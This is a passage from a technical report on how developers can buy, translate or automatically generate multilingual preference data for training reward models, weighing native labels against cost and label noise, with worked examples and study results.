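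The numbers from the Python experiments are not a reliable guide to how fast accuracy rises with preference data. Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target, Python, and only models that learn to predict text. They say it is unclear how far the results extend to supervised or reinforcement learning, and fitting a reward model to human choices is a form of supervised learning.

### Thirteen languages in one reward model

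The 8,063 multilingual pairs from Wang and colleagues suit this question because the prompts come from real users and the annotators are fluent. They include about 2,430 pairs in Chinese, 840 in Korean and 170 in Indonesian. On the invented curve with n0 = 1,000, the Chinese pairs would close about half of the gap and the Indonesian pairs about 8%.

Fewer pairs than this reach the reward model. Annotators graded how much better one answer was than the other, and Wang and colleagues excluded from training every pair whose average grade was a tie. Judgements in the multilingual part cluster around a tie, while those in the English parts mostly favour one answer clearly. This may be because the vendor for the multilingual part trained its annotators to be more cautious, or because the prompts, which were older and perhaps easier, often produced two good answers. The n in the learning curve should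 therefore count only usable pairs, and a developer may pay for many more.

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the multilingual pairs and another on the 32,413 English ones, both starting from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They compared the two on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, English tests that are harder than RewardBench. The multilingual model scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4% against 79.9%) and lower on JudgeBench (69.4% against 73.7%). It therefore judged English answers about as well as the model trained on English, with a quarter as many pairs, in 13 other languages. Developers usually count on transfer in the opposite direction, from English to other languages. Because both tests are in English, the scores don't show how accurate either model is in Korean.

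The multilingual model's advantage on RM-Bench came mainly from choosing long incorrect answers less often. When the correct and incorrect answers were both short, each model chose correctly about 85% of the time. When the incorrect answer was long, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's only to 78.3%. Training on the English pairs had apparently produced a stronger preference for length, which has little to do with language.

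Training on all the pairs together gave 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, lower on both tests than training on either set alone. This contradicts the learning-curve formula, in which an extra pair can never reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the different habits that models learn from the two sets. Combining the sets worked better for the generative reward models they also trained. On JudgeBench, the generative model trained on all the pairs scored 75.1%, ahead of the English one (73.4%) and the multilingual one (72.3%).

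The English subsets are another reason not to rely on counts alone, because the type of pair mattered more than the number. A reward model trained on 4,918 science and mathematics pairs scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, while one trained on 18,638 general pairs scored 77.1%.

### A hundred pairs in each of 47 language varieties

Meta's *MENLO* has far less data per language variety, roughly 137 pairs. More than a quarter of these are in the test set, which leaves about 100 per variety for training and developing prompts. The questions test fluency, tone, local tone and local facts, such as how to ask politely for a second helping at a family gathering in a particular country. Native speakers translated and localised the questions from English templates, and at least three annotators from the region rated each pair of answers from 1 to 5.

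Before any training, the best of eight language models agreed with the annotators on which answer was better, or that the two were tied, in 59.2% of pairs. Guessing randomly among the three outcomes would get about a third right.

The Meta team then trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama4-Scout, to judge answers. Reinforcement learning worked better than training the models to imitate correct judgements. The best version of Llama4-Scout scored higher overall than the commercial models, and it agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The team also used the trained Qwen3-4B judge as a reward model to improve Qwen3-4B itself. Human raters confirmed that the answers had improved, but the gain was 0.6 points larger when language models rated the same answers.

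This is encouraging for a developer who can afford only 100 pairs per language. But each judge learned from all 47 varieties at once, so the results cannot show how much of its accuracy in Polish came from Polish pairs. Some of the improvement may come from learning how the annotators used the rating scale, which is the same in every language.

*MENLO* also found that models judge better, without any training data, when they see both answers together. Qwen3-4B's ratings implied the right preference in 40.5% of pairs when it rated each answer separately, and in 57.1% when it saw both together. The other seven models gained between 10 and 18 points from the same change. Developers who use a language model as a judge should make this change before measuring the English gap, or they may pay native speakers to fix a problem that better prompting would solve.

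### Size and order in a 72-language training set

Anugraha and colleagues used 100,000 examples in 72 languages, an average of nearly 1,400 per language, but this is not a count of native preference pairs. The human preferences come from Chatbot Arena and from the set by Wang and colleagues, and the rest are general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety examples. The team also compared training sets of different sizes, but with this mixture, total size doesn't measure the number of native pairs in a language.

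The resulting reward models outperformed GPT-OSS-120B, the much larger model that had supplied their training explanations. In a separate study covering 12 languages, 20 annotators often preferred the new models' reasoning to that of existing reward models, even in some languages that had very little digital text and were absent from the training data. For those languages n was zero, so the improvement had to come through n0.

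The team also tried several orders for presenting the examples, including random order and English first. Going from easiest to hardest worked best. Easy examples were those that a smaller model usually judged correctly, and ties were broken by putting shorter examples first. The team compared the orders by their accuracy on held-out pairs from Wang and colleagues. Most of those pairs are in English, so another order might suit a language with few examples. Still, ordering the examples is another way to get more from the same annotations at no extra cost.

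### Learning a better starting point

Lin and colleagues designed their method to help a model learn more from the first few pairs in a new language. It uses meta-learning, which trains a model on several tasks so that it can learn another quickly. Here each language is a task, and the method searches for model parameters from which a little training in any one language produces a good result.

Ordinary pooled training looks for parameters ω that give a low average loss across languages. Lin and colleagues minimise the average loss after one step of learning:

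L_M(ω) = average over languages τ of L(ω − α·∇L(ω; τ); τ)

L(ω; τ) is the preference loss in language τ, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and α is the size of the learning step. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a few of the languages that have plenty of data.
2. For each language, copy the current parameters and adjust the copy by one step on a small batch of pairs.
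3. Measure how well each adjusted copy does on fresh pairs in its own language.
4. Change the original parameters in the direction that would have made the adjusted copies better.

The developer then takes the final parameters and trains them in the usual way on its few pairs in the new language.

A model with a single parameter w shows why meta-learning differs from pooling. Suppose the loss is ½w² in language A and 2(w − 1)² in language B, so the best w is 0 for A and 1 for B. Pooled training settles at 0.8, close to B's optimum, because the same error adds more loss in B. But B's steeper loss also makes the model learn B faster. With a step size of 0.2, one step covers 80% of the remaining distance in B and only 20% in A. Meta-learning therefore starts at 0.2, close to A's optimum, and after one step in either language the model is 0.16 from that language's optimum. From the pooled starting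 point, one step in A leaves the model 0.64 from A's optimum.

Lin and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a starting point within 2ασ/m of the one that minimizes L_M, where σ limits how much the gradients differ between languages and m measures how sharply L_M curves around its minimum. The proof covers only reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, unlike large neural networks. They prove a similar result for Direct Preference Optimization, again for a simplified model. Neither result gives an accuracy for 100 pairs, so a developer cannot use them to decide how many pairs to buy.

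The experiments are more informative. The main ones use Okapi, a dataset with about 42,000 preference pairs in each of 26 languages. Okapi derives from English instructions, so its pairs are not native preference data. For Direct Preference Optimization, Lin and colleagues meta-trained a model on 12,000 pairs from each of four Romance languages, then adapted it to a fifth. They compared this with pooled training on the same four languages and with ordinary training on pairs from the target language alone.

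The table shows win rates for BLOOM, an older open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters. A win means a separate reward model, trained on the full preference dataset, scored the trained model's answer higher than the original model's.

| Target language | Target-language pairs | Ordinary training | Pooled start | Meta-learned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 100 | 52.1% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
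| French | 8,000 | 64.9% | 56.9% | 65.2% |
| French | 40,000 | 67.4% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Catalan | 100 | 50.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Catalan | 8,000 | 59.5% | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Catalan | 40,000 | 68.2% | 71.1% | 68.2% |
| Romanian | 100 | 57.3% | 58.2% | 62.8% |
| Romanian | 8,000 | 59.1% | 63.0% | 64.5% |
| Romanian | 40,000 | 65.3% | 69.6% | 67.3% |

With 100 Romanian pairs, the meta-learned model did better than ordinary training on 8,000 pairs but worse than ordinary training on 40,000. The effective data transferred from the other four languages was therefore between 8,000 and 40,000 Romanian pairs. For French and Catalan it was less than 8,000 pairs, so the benefit of transfer can evidently differ greatly between closely related languages.

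Meta-learning lost its advantage over pooling with more data, and at 40,000 pairs pooling gave the better starting point in all three languages. Lin and colleagues expected the benefit of meta-learning to shrink once the new language had more data than the meta-training had used. For most languages a developer might add, 100 pairs is more realistic than 40,000.

Accuracy doesn't follow a clean learning curve in these results. Under ordinary training, French gained 13 points from the first 8,000 pairs and less than 3 from the next 32,000, roughly as a power law would predict. Romanian gained about 2 points and then 6. The runs with 40,000 pairs also trained for ten times as many steps, so the amount of data was not the only thing that changed. French accuracy from the pooled start fell between 100 and 8,000 pairs, which suggests considerable noise.

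Lin and colleagues also meta-trained reward models, again on Romance languages, and adapted them to Arabic, Slovak and Indonesian with 100 preference pairs each. These models were more accurate throughout adaptation than those without meta-training. The experiments include no other measurements of reward accuracy, and these only track training on the same 100 pairs, so they don't show how much another 100 would add.

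The benefit of meta-learning varied widely by language when these reward models were used to train a very small version of Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters. In Indonesian, the model's win rate was 82.1% with meta-learning and 48.7% without it, the largest difference in the study. In Slovak, the win rate was 77.3% with meta-learning and 76.2% without it.

High win rates over such a weak model can overstate the benefit. In one example, a Romanian prompt asked for three marketing strategies. The original Gemma model replied in English, and the meta-trained model replied mostly in Romanian, with malformed phrases. A hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to answer in the right language, but learning which of two fluent Romanian answers a Romanian would prefer is much harder.

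The choice of meta-training languages made little difference when French was the target. Results were similar for three groups: Romance languages; Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi; and Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. This result comes from a single target language, but it agrees with the earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that similarity between languages did little to predict transfer.

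A developer that already has preference data in several languages can try the method with little computing time or money. Meta-training the BLOOM reward model took ten hours on one Nvidia H200, compared with eight hours for pooled training, and adapting it to a new language took 15 minutes. The labour for 100 Korean pairs would cost about $310.

### Estimating the curve from a pilot

A developer can estimate its own curve from a single batch of native pairs. If it buys 1,000, it can train reward models on 0, 250, 500 and 1,000 of them, with the same English pairs each time, and fit the formula to the four accuracies. Repeating the training with different random subsets of 250 and 500 would show how much the result depends on which pairs were included.

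A pilot of this size gives a fair estimate of how much the next few hundred pairs will add, but a poor estimate of where accuracy will level off. Suppose the true curve is the invented one from before, with e = 0.10. A second curve, with e = 0.18, n0 = 1,000, b = 1.04 and k chosen to match, also starts at 77.4% and reaches 79.8% at 1,000 pairs. Between those points they differ by at most 0.2 points, which is too little to detect with an ordinary test set. At 9,000 pairs, however, the first curve reaches 83.7% and the second 81.6%, so native data would have closed 83% of the gap under the first curve and 55% under the second.

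The two curves imply very different budgets. With e = 0.18, accuracy cannot exceed 82%, and most of the money spent after the first few thousand pairs would be wasted. Zero-shot accuracy can't be used to tell which case applies, since it is 77.4% in both.

Buying in stages is therefore safer than committing the whole sum after a pilot. By 4,000 pairs the two curves are 1.1 points apart, and the developer could begin to distinguish them with a large enough test set. If it stops there, it has spent $12,400 on Korean labour instead of $27,900 and can move the rest to a language where accuracy is still rising.

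## When can translated or machine-labelled preferences replace native ones?

Translated and machine-made labels can replace native ones when their errors are random, because a developer can make up for random errors by using more labels. More labels won't correct errors that all point the same way. For example, if the English annotators never had to think about Korean politeness, a reward model won't learn about it from their translated labels, however many there are.

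Native judgements also cost far more, so a developer has to weigh price against quality. The most complete method for doing this comes from another task, question answering. *On the Economics of Multilingual Few-shot Learning* (Ahuja, Choudhury and Dandapat, 2022) compares machine-translated examples with manual ones, which people write or translate.

### The cheapest mix of translated and manual data

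Economists use production functions to relate a factory's output to the labour and machinery it employs. Ahuja and colleagues treat accuracy as the output, manual examples as the labour and translated examples as the machinery. With T translated and M manual examples in a language,

accuracy = a_zs + a_t·T^α_t + a_m·M^α_m

Here a_zs is the zero-shot accuracy, and a_t and a_m set how much each kind of data contributes. The exponents α_t and α_m lie between 0 and 1 and set how quickly returns diminish. If a translated example costs c_t and a manual one c_m, the total cost is

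C = c_t·T + c_m·M

On a graph with T along the bottom and M up the side, the mixes that reach 70% accuracy, for example, form a curve. The curve slopes downward because a developer with more translated examples needs fewer manual ones. The mixes that cost $1,000 form a straight line, and cheaper mixes lie on parallel lines closer to the origin.

The cheapest mix that reaches 70% is at the point where the curve just touches one of these lines. If the curve crossed the line at that point, the developer could swap some examples of one kind for the other and still reach 70% for less money.

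Where they touch, the curve and the line have the same slope. The line's slope is −c_t/c_m. To find the curve's slope, change T and M by small amounts that leave accuracy the same:

a_t·α_t·T^(α_t−1)·dT + a_m·α_m·M^(α_m−1)·dM = 0

This gives dM/dT, the slope of the curve. Setting it equal to −c_t/c_m and rearranging gives

a_t·α_t·T^(α_t−1) / c_t = a_m·α_m·M^(α_m−1) / c_m

Each side is a marginal gain per dollar, so in the cheapest mix the last dollar adds the same accuracy whichever kind of data it buys. Solving for M gives the number of manual examples that goes with T translated ones:

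M = (c_t·a_m·α_m / (c_m·a_t·α_t))^(1/(1−α_m)) · T^((1−α_t)/(1−α_m))

If the two exponents are equal, M is a fixed multiple of T, and the best mix is the same at every budget. If α_m is smaller, returns to manual data diminish faster, and the share of translated data should grow with the budget until the developer has translated all its English examples. After that, more accuracy has to come from manual data.

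### What translation added in eight languages

Ahuja and colleagues tried this on TyDiQA-GoldP, a set of questions each paired with a passage containing the answer. The model has to select the answer from the passage, and its F1 score measures how well the selected words overlap with the correct answer.

Ahuja and colleagues used mBERT, an early multilingual model with about 178 million parameters. They translated up to 3,696 English examples into Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu with Microsoft's Azure Translator. For each of the eight languages, they combined five amounts of translated data, eleven of manual data and seven of English data. This made 3,080 configurations in total, and they trained each one three times.

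For Swahili, with all the English data available, the fitted values were a_t = 0.052, α_t = 0.42, a_m = 1.1 and α_m = 0.37. The exponents α_t and α_m are close, so Ahuja and colleagues treated them as equal to get a quick estimate. If a translated example costs a tenth as much as a manual one, the cheapest mix has about 3.2 manual examples for every translated one. If it costs a hundredth as much, the cheapest mix has about one manual example for every twelve translated ones.

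For 1,000 translated examples and the same fitted values, the full formula gives about half as many manual examples as the quick estimate because the exponents differ slightly.

| Price of a translated example, relative to a manual one | Manual examples per translated one, quick estimate | Full formula, 1,000 translated examples | Share of money spent on manual examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 94% |
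| 1/100 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 80% |

Most of the money goes to manual data in both cases. At the lower price, the full formula gives 40 manual examples and 1,000 translated ones. The manual examples add about 4.3 points to the F1 score, compared with about 0.9 for the translated ones.

The fitted values suggest that translation does no better in the other languages. The next table uses them to estimate the gain from translating every available English example, with either 2,000 or 3,696 English examples. The last column gives the gain from 1,000 manual examples in the larger case.

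| Language | Translating 2,000 examples | Translating 3,696 examples | 1,000 manual examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.5 points | 0.4 points | 9 points |
| Bengali | 2.5 | 0.2 | 18 |
| Finnish | 3.1 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Indonesian | 1.0 | 0.0 | 9 |
| Korean | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9 |
| Russian | 0.8 | 0.0 | 8 |
| Swahili | 2.4 | 1.6 | 14 |
| Telugu | 1.6 | 0.0 | 34 |

Translation helped less when there was already more English data, presumably because the model had already learned most of what it could learn from the translations. These figures are rough, since the formula's predictions for configurations held out from the fitting were off by about 6 points, more than the whole estimated effect of translation. A more flexible statistical method was off by 2.4 points and showed similar trends.

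Ahuja and colleagues conclude that unless translation is free, the cheapest mix always includes some manual data. This follows partly from the formula they chose. With an exponent below 1, the first manual example has an infinite marginal gain, so a mix without manual data can never be cheapest. In the learning curve with the constant n0, the first native pair adds only a finite amount, so a developer with very little money might do best to buy only translations.

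### Carrying the method over to preferences

A developer could use the same method for a reward model by training on several mixes of translated and native pairs, fitting the formula to the resulting accuracies and solving for the cheapest mix. But the developer must already have some of both kinds of data, a limitation Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge.

The numbers are much less likely to apply to reward models, because these now start from base models many times larger than mBERT and because choosing the better of two answers is a different task from picking words out of a passage.

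Prices would differ too. Ahuja and colleagues put the cost of translating one example at $0.007. If a preference pair has ten times as much text, translating it would cost $0.07, about 2% of the labour cost of a Korean pair ($3.10) and 13% of that of a Tamil pair ($0.55). With the Swahili values and 1,000 translated pairs, the cheapest mix would include about 150 native pairs at the Korean price and 2,300 at the Tamil price. The Swahili values come from question answering and are not a sound basis for planning a budget, but this example shows that wages alone could change the cheapest mix a great deal.

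The biggest difference from question-answering data is that translation can make a preference label wrong, because it may damage the better answer or fix flaws in the worse one. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932, the answer to a question about the opening date is still 1932 after translation.

The simplest way to allow for this is to suppose that each label has the same probability ε of being reversed. *Provably Robust DPO* (*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) is the full study) builds on this assumption, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss:

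corrected loss = ((1 − ε)·L(a, b) − ε·L(b, a)) / (1 − 2ε)

L(a, b) is the ordinary loss when the label marks answer a as better, and L(b, a) is the loss with the label reversed. Suppose a is better, and the label is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. Averaged over both cases, the L(b, a) terms cancel and L(a, b) has the coefficient ((1 − ε)² − ε²) / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1, so the average is the loss that correct labels would have given.

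The correction needs a value for ε, which a developer can choose by testing several on held-out pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 5–20% as the range for most human annotation. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the correction's denominator is zero.

Noisy labels are less informative than clean ones even after the average is corrected. If labels count as +1 or −1, randomly reversing a fraction ε of them multiplies their average by 1 − 2ε, while the scatter around it stays about the same when preferences are close. Reaching a given precision then takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, so as a rule of thumb, a noisy label is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one.

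| Share of labels reversed | Value relative to a clean label | Noisy labels needed to match one clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 35% | 0.09 | 11 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 |

When native speakers checked M-RewardBench, they at first disagreed with 13–20% of the labels carried over from English. Even if all of those labels were wrong, two or three translated pairs would be as useful as one native pair, at a small fraction of the price. Random errors at this rate are therefore little reason to buy native labels.

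### A Japanese reward model from English judgements

Translation also causes systematic errors. Yang describes several that came up at Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, in *Building a Strong Japanese Reward Model on PLaMo*. The company wanted a Japanese reward model it could use commercially, but native Japanese preference data was scarce, so it relied almost entirely on English pairs that Nvidia had released under a permissive licence.

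Yang first had to build a Japanese test by translating RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Yang initially tried translating the prompt, the better answer and the worse answer separately. The Japanese read well, but the translator tended to correct the faults that made the worse answer worse. It also chose words inconsistently, translating "bastard princess" with a word for "selfish" in one place and a transliteration of "buster" in another.

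Translating the prompt and both answers together largely solved this. Five reward models trained on neither version all scored higher on the test translated this way, by about three points on average. Preserving the differences between answers presumably matters for training pairs too, and Yang translated those the same way.

The second problem was that the reward models had apparently learned to favour the style of the translator that produced their training data. Yang made three Japanese versions of the test, using Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the company's own translation model, plamo-translate. Each reward model scored highest on the version from its own translator. The model trained on Gemma's translations scored 85.5% on Gemma's version and 72.1% on plamo-translate's. Some of that difference may come from the quality of the two translations, but the other two reward models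 showed the same pattern.

To reduce this self-translation bias, Yang averaged the scores over all three versions, then compared reward models trained on the same judgements in three forms:

- The English originals gave 81.0% accuracy in English.
- The Japanese translations alone gave 73.4% in English and no real gain in Japanese. There had seemed to be a gain, but only on the test from the same translator.
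- The English originals and the Japanese translations together gave the highest Japanese accuracy and kept almost all of the English accuracy.

The second result matches Hong and colleagues' finding that small reward models did better with English pairs than with translations. The third shows that translations can still help when the English originals stay in the training set. But accuracy eventually fell as Yang combined up to seven preference datasets, and the balance between task types mattered more than the number of sources.

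The final model has 31 billion parameters and was trained on about 81,000 pairs. It averaged 82.9% on the three Japanese tests, compared with 82.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and 77.9% for the best open model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. In English, it scored 80.9%, below the Nvidia model's 82.6%.

Averaging the three tests doesn't remove the bias completely. The final model trained on translations from plamo-translate, which also translated one of the tests, while the Nvidia and Skywork models had trained on none of the three translators' output. A six-point advantage on that test would add two points to the final model's average, which is more than its lead over Nvidia's model. The same bias could account for some of the gain from mixing English and Japanese. It makes the poor result for translations alone more convincing, because that model had the same advantage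 and still didn't beat the English one.

Yang did not train any version on native Japanese pairs or test on prompts written by Japanese speakers. The study shows how to get more out of translated judgements, but not what a native judgement would have added or how much a developer should pay for one.

### Labels from an English-aligned model

Translation reuses existing answers and the judgements already made about them. A developer can also have a model write new answers in the target language and label them automatically, which removes the limit on the number of preference pairs.

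Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, did this without a separate reward model. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on English preferences with Direct Preference Optimization, and compared it with the version from before that training. If the trained model is much more likely than the earlier one to write a certain answer, the answer probably has qualities that the English labels rewarded.

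For Spanish, each round of the method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten answers to a Spanish prompt.
2. The developer replaces the Spanish prompt with its English version, plus an instruction to answer in Spanish.
3. Each answer gets a score: β·log(p_aligned / p_original) − α·length. The two probabilities are those that the aligned and original models give the Spanish answer after the English prompt. The constant β sets the scale, and α penalises long answers.
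4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, and the model trains on such pairs in all the languages.

The English prompt in step 2 keeps the scoring close to what the model learned in English and avoids translating the answers. To check the labels, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 100 pairs in each language. Averaged over Spanish, Russian, German and French, it agreed with the labels 65% of the time. Agreement was 56% when they scored with the prompt in its original language, and 47%, slightly worse than guessing, when they translated the answers into English before scoring.

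A conventional reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored 62%, but there were too few pairs to distinguish this from 65%. If GPT-4o was always right, a third of the new labels were wrong, and it would take about eleven of them to match one clean label.

However, they cost almost nothing, and the trained model did improve. After two rounds with 3,000 prompts per language, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 and averaged across English and the four other languages, rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. Much of this gain came from longer answers, which language models tend to favour when judging. Correcting for length reduced the gain from 12.7 points to 6.0.

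In a second experiment, the uncorrected win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. Labelling can identify a good answer only if the model has written one, and Llama 3 was probably too weak in Swahili to do that often.

### Pairs from the model's own answers

*CROCO*, from Zhang and colleagues, also trains a model on its own answers but labels them with an ordinary reward model. They machine-translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and had the model write 64 answers to each prompt in each language. The Skywork reward model, whose training preference pairs were all in English, then scored every answer.

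Of the 64 answers, the highest-scoring becomes the preferred one, and the one whose score is closest to μ − 2σ becomes the rejected one, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. If the scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the method rejects the answer nearest to 4. This follows earlier work in English, which found that a rejected answer near this level gave better results than the lowest-scoring one.

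For this to work, the reward model only has to rank the answers within each language correctly. Its scores don't have to mean the same thing in Danish and Italian. Zhang and colleagues found that the score distributions looked similar across languages, but they did not measure how well the rankings matched those of native speakers.

They trained two models, both on one language at a time and on all languages together, and tested them on language and knowledge tasks in the six languages and English. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of the 14 cases, by at most 3.6 points. The smaller aya-3B improved in 7 of 14 according to the results table, although the text gives 11, and none of its scores changed by more than 0.6 points.

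The improvement was clearer in open-ended writing. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, EuroLLM's answers beat those of the untrained version 54–58% of the time, and aya's did 56–66% of the time. A second judge, Magistral, gave smaller margins and put the trained aya slightly behind the untrained version in Danish and English. EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when Zhang and colleagues trained it on each language separately. No people rated the answers.

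In the same experiments, training a model to imitate translated answers lowered its score by up to 11.3 points, while training it on pairs of its own answers to translated prompts never lowered it by more than 1.3 points. A model that imitates translated answers copies their faults, but odd phrasing in a translated prompt affects both answers in a pair, so the ranking can still be right.

Automatic pairs worked better when the answers came from the model being trained. EuroLLM gained at most 1.7 points from pairs of answers written by aya, and often gained nothing. A developer that switches to a new base model should therefore regenerate its automatic pairs. Native labels on answers from the old model might lose some of their value for the same reason, but this study did not test that.

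Zhang and colleagues also report that Yang and colleagues' model, trained with implicit rewards, scored 3.6 to 10 points below the untrained EuroLLM-9B. This is weak evidence against the method because the model started from Llama 3, which may be worse at these tasks.

### Human corrections as preference pairs

When professionals correct machine translations, their corrections can serve as preferences. The source sentence is the prompt, the corrected translation is the preferred answer, and the raw machine output is the rejected one. *Tower+* (2025), a family of multilingual models for translation and general tasks, uses such pairs. A developer may be able to get them without commissioning any new work.

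Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, built a training set of 800 of these pairs, 100 for each of eight languages. They expected multilingual pairs to be noisy and changed the loss to give the model a stronger signal from clear preferences than from doubtful ones:

loss = −log σ(β·(log p_w − log p_l) + α·(log p_w / log p_l))

Here p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the model gives the preferred answer and the other one. The first part resembles the usual loss, and the ratio is new. Because logarithms of probabilities are negative, the ratio shrinks when the model clearly favours the preferred answer. If log p_w is −50 and log p_l is −60, the ratio is 0.83. If the model favours the wrong answer and the values are swapped, it is 1.2. Pokharel and colleagues describe the ratio as growing when the model clearly favours the preferred answer, so the mechanism they describe is probably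 not why the method works.

Even so, reward accuracy was 16% higher on average than with standard Direct Preference Optimization, and it rose in every language except English. This is a narrow test, since it measures only whether a model ranks a corrected translation above a raw one. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that GPT-4 Turbo grades from 1 to 10, the average over seven languages was 7.40, compared with 7.09 for the standard method and 7.03 for the untrained model. In German, the untrained model scored highest.

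Corrections need some filtering before use. In a German example from Pokharel and colleagues, the preferred and rejected answers are the same sentence, presumably because the translator found nothing to fix. A model can learn nothing from such a pair. Even a good correction only records which of two translations is better, not whether the answer was helpful, too blunt or suitable for a Turkish reader.

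### Judgements that automatic labels can't supply

Labels from an English-trained model can only reflect preferences that English speakers expressed. Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work, and the Skywork labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiments have the same limit. Such labels would probably be close to random for pairs of responses that differ only in Korean politeness.

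On some questions, automatic labels are worse than random. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, favours machine-translated text over text written by people. The bias was slight in languages with plenty of digital text and much stronger in those with little. It was also stronger when the model's internal representation of a text was close to English or when the text was easy to predict. A developer that used such a judge to label Tamil answers could end up training its model to sound translated.

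Reward models can also overrate answers from the model they were built on. *Tower+* found this tendency in reward models built on Gemma 2, and used a different reward model to choose its pairs. More labels from the same source would only repeat either bias.

The best evidence for native judgements on cultural questions comes from *CARE*. Its annotators graded answers from nine language models to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Many existing questions were too general, and few dealt with social norms or everyday habits, so the team asked international students to write new ones, drawing on social media posts about culture shock. Native speakers therefore contributed questions as well as judgements, and no labelling method can make up for missing questions.

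Training on these judgements worked better than training on general preference sets 3 to 17 times larger, several of them translated from English. With 644 questions in the Arabic training set, Gemma2-9B's average score on Arab culture rose from 5.33 to 5.84 out of 10. Its Chinese score rose from 6.49 to 6.89 and its Japanese score from 5.09 to 5.28.

This doesn't isolate the value of a native label, because the larger sets also covered different topics. One of them, by Wang and colleagues, already had labels from human annotators fluent in the language. A fairer test would give the same cultural questions to native speakers and to a language model, then train on each set of labels.

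A smaller study, *DaKultur* (Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot, 2025), supports the same conclusion. In it, 63 Danish speakers tried out language models on tasks that required knowledge of Danish culture. Based on 1,038 exchanges, the study found that machine-translated data was not enough to adapt a model to Danish culture, and that training on data from native speakers could more than double the share of answers people accepted. The study compared training data in general rather than preference labels specifically, so the effect of native preference labels could be smaller.

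### When a native label is worth its price

Under the rule of thumb for random errors, a native label is the better purchase when

c_native / c_automatic < 1 / (1 − 2ε)²

If a native Korean pair costs $3.10 and a translated one costs $0.07, native pairs are better value only when the error rate of the translated labels, ε, exceeds about 42%. For Tamil, where a native pair costs $0.55, the threshold is about 32%. Few translated datasets have error rates that high overall, but some kinds of prompt within them could.

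A developer can test whether automatic labels can replace native ones by asking native speakers to judge a few hundred of the same pairs. The table shows an invented result for 300 Korean pairs, which would cost about $930 in labour to judge.

| Type of prompt | Automatic labels that native speakers reject | Automatic labels needed to match one native label | Their cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 of 100 | 1.3 | $0.09 |
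| Safety | 15 of 100 | 2.0 | $0.14 |
| Everyday chat | 44 of 100 | 69 | $4.86 |

In this example, only everyday chat justifies native labels at $3.10. With 100 pairs, the true rejection rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower, so the chat result supports buying more native pairs in stages and checking whether accuracy rises. Native speakers also disagree with one another, so if two Korean annotators differ on 20% of chat pairs, the developer shouldn't count all 44 rejections as errors in the automatic labels.

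The rejected labels are worth reading as well as counting. The rule of thumb relies on errors being scattered and cancelling out. If 12 of the 15 safety disagreements involved the same local slur, those errors would recur in every new batch, so native labels would be worth buying for that subject even though the overall disagreement rate is low.

The choice of pairs to annotate also affects the cost. If 15% of chat prompts depend on politeness and annotators judge a random sample, each judgement that involves politeness costs $3.10 / 0.15, or about $21. Selecting those prompts beforehand reduces the cost to $3.10.

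The base model has to be good enough to benefit from native judgements. In *CARE*, they barely helped Mistral-7B, whose score on Japanese culture went from 2.34 to 2.35. For a model that weak in a language, more text in the language or a better base model is probably a better use of the money.

Native labels can also improve automatic ones. Training on *MENLO*'s native judgements made language models substantially better judges, although their judgements still differed from those of human annotators. If a few hundred Korean judgements can improve a model that then scores 50,000 pairs, each judgement may be worth far more than its $3.10, even where native labels would cost too much to use as training pairs.

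## In what proportions should languages be mixed in training?

Preference training in several languages usually works better than training in English alone, even when the total number of examples stays the same. It is less clear how evenly to divide the examples among the languages. Most research on this question is about pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the findings may not apply to reward models.

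Choosing a mixing ratio is a separate decision from buying data. A developer can raise Swahili's share of training by repeating existing Swahili judgements more often instead of buying new ones, so trying several ratios costs only computing time. Leaving data out can also help. Wang and colleagues got a better reward model from their multilingual pairs alone than with the English ones added.

### Temperature sampling

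The simplest mixing ratio follows the data, so a language with 1% of the pairs supplies 1% of the training examples and has little influence on the result. Temperature sampling raises the shares of small languages. For a language l with n_l pairs,

share of l = n_l^(1/T) / (n_1^(1/T) + n_2^(1/T) + … + n_L^(1/T))

At a temperature T of 1, the shares follow the data. As T grows, they approach an equal split.

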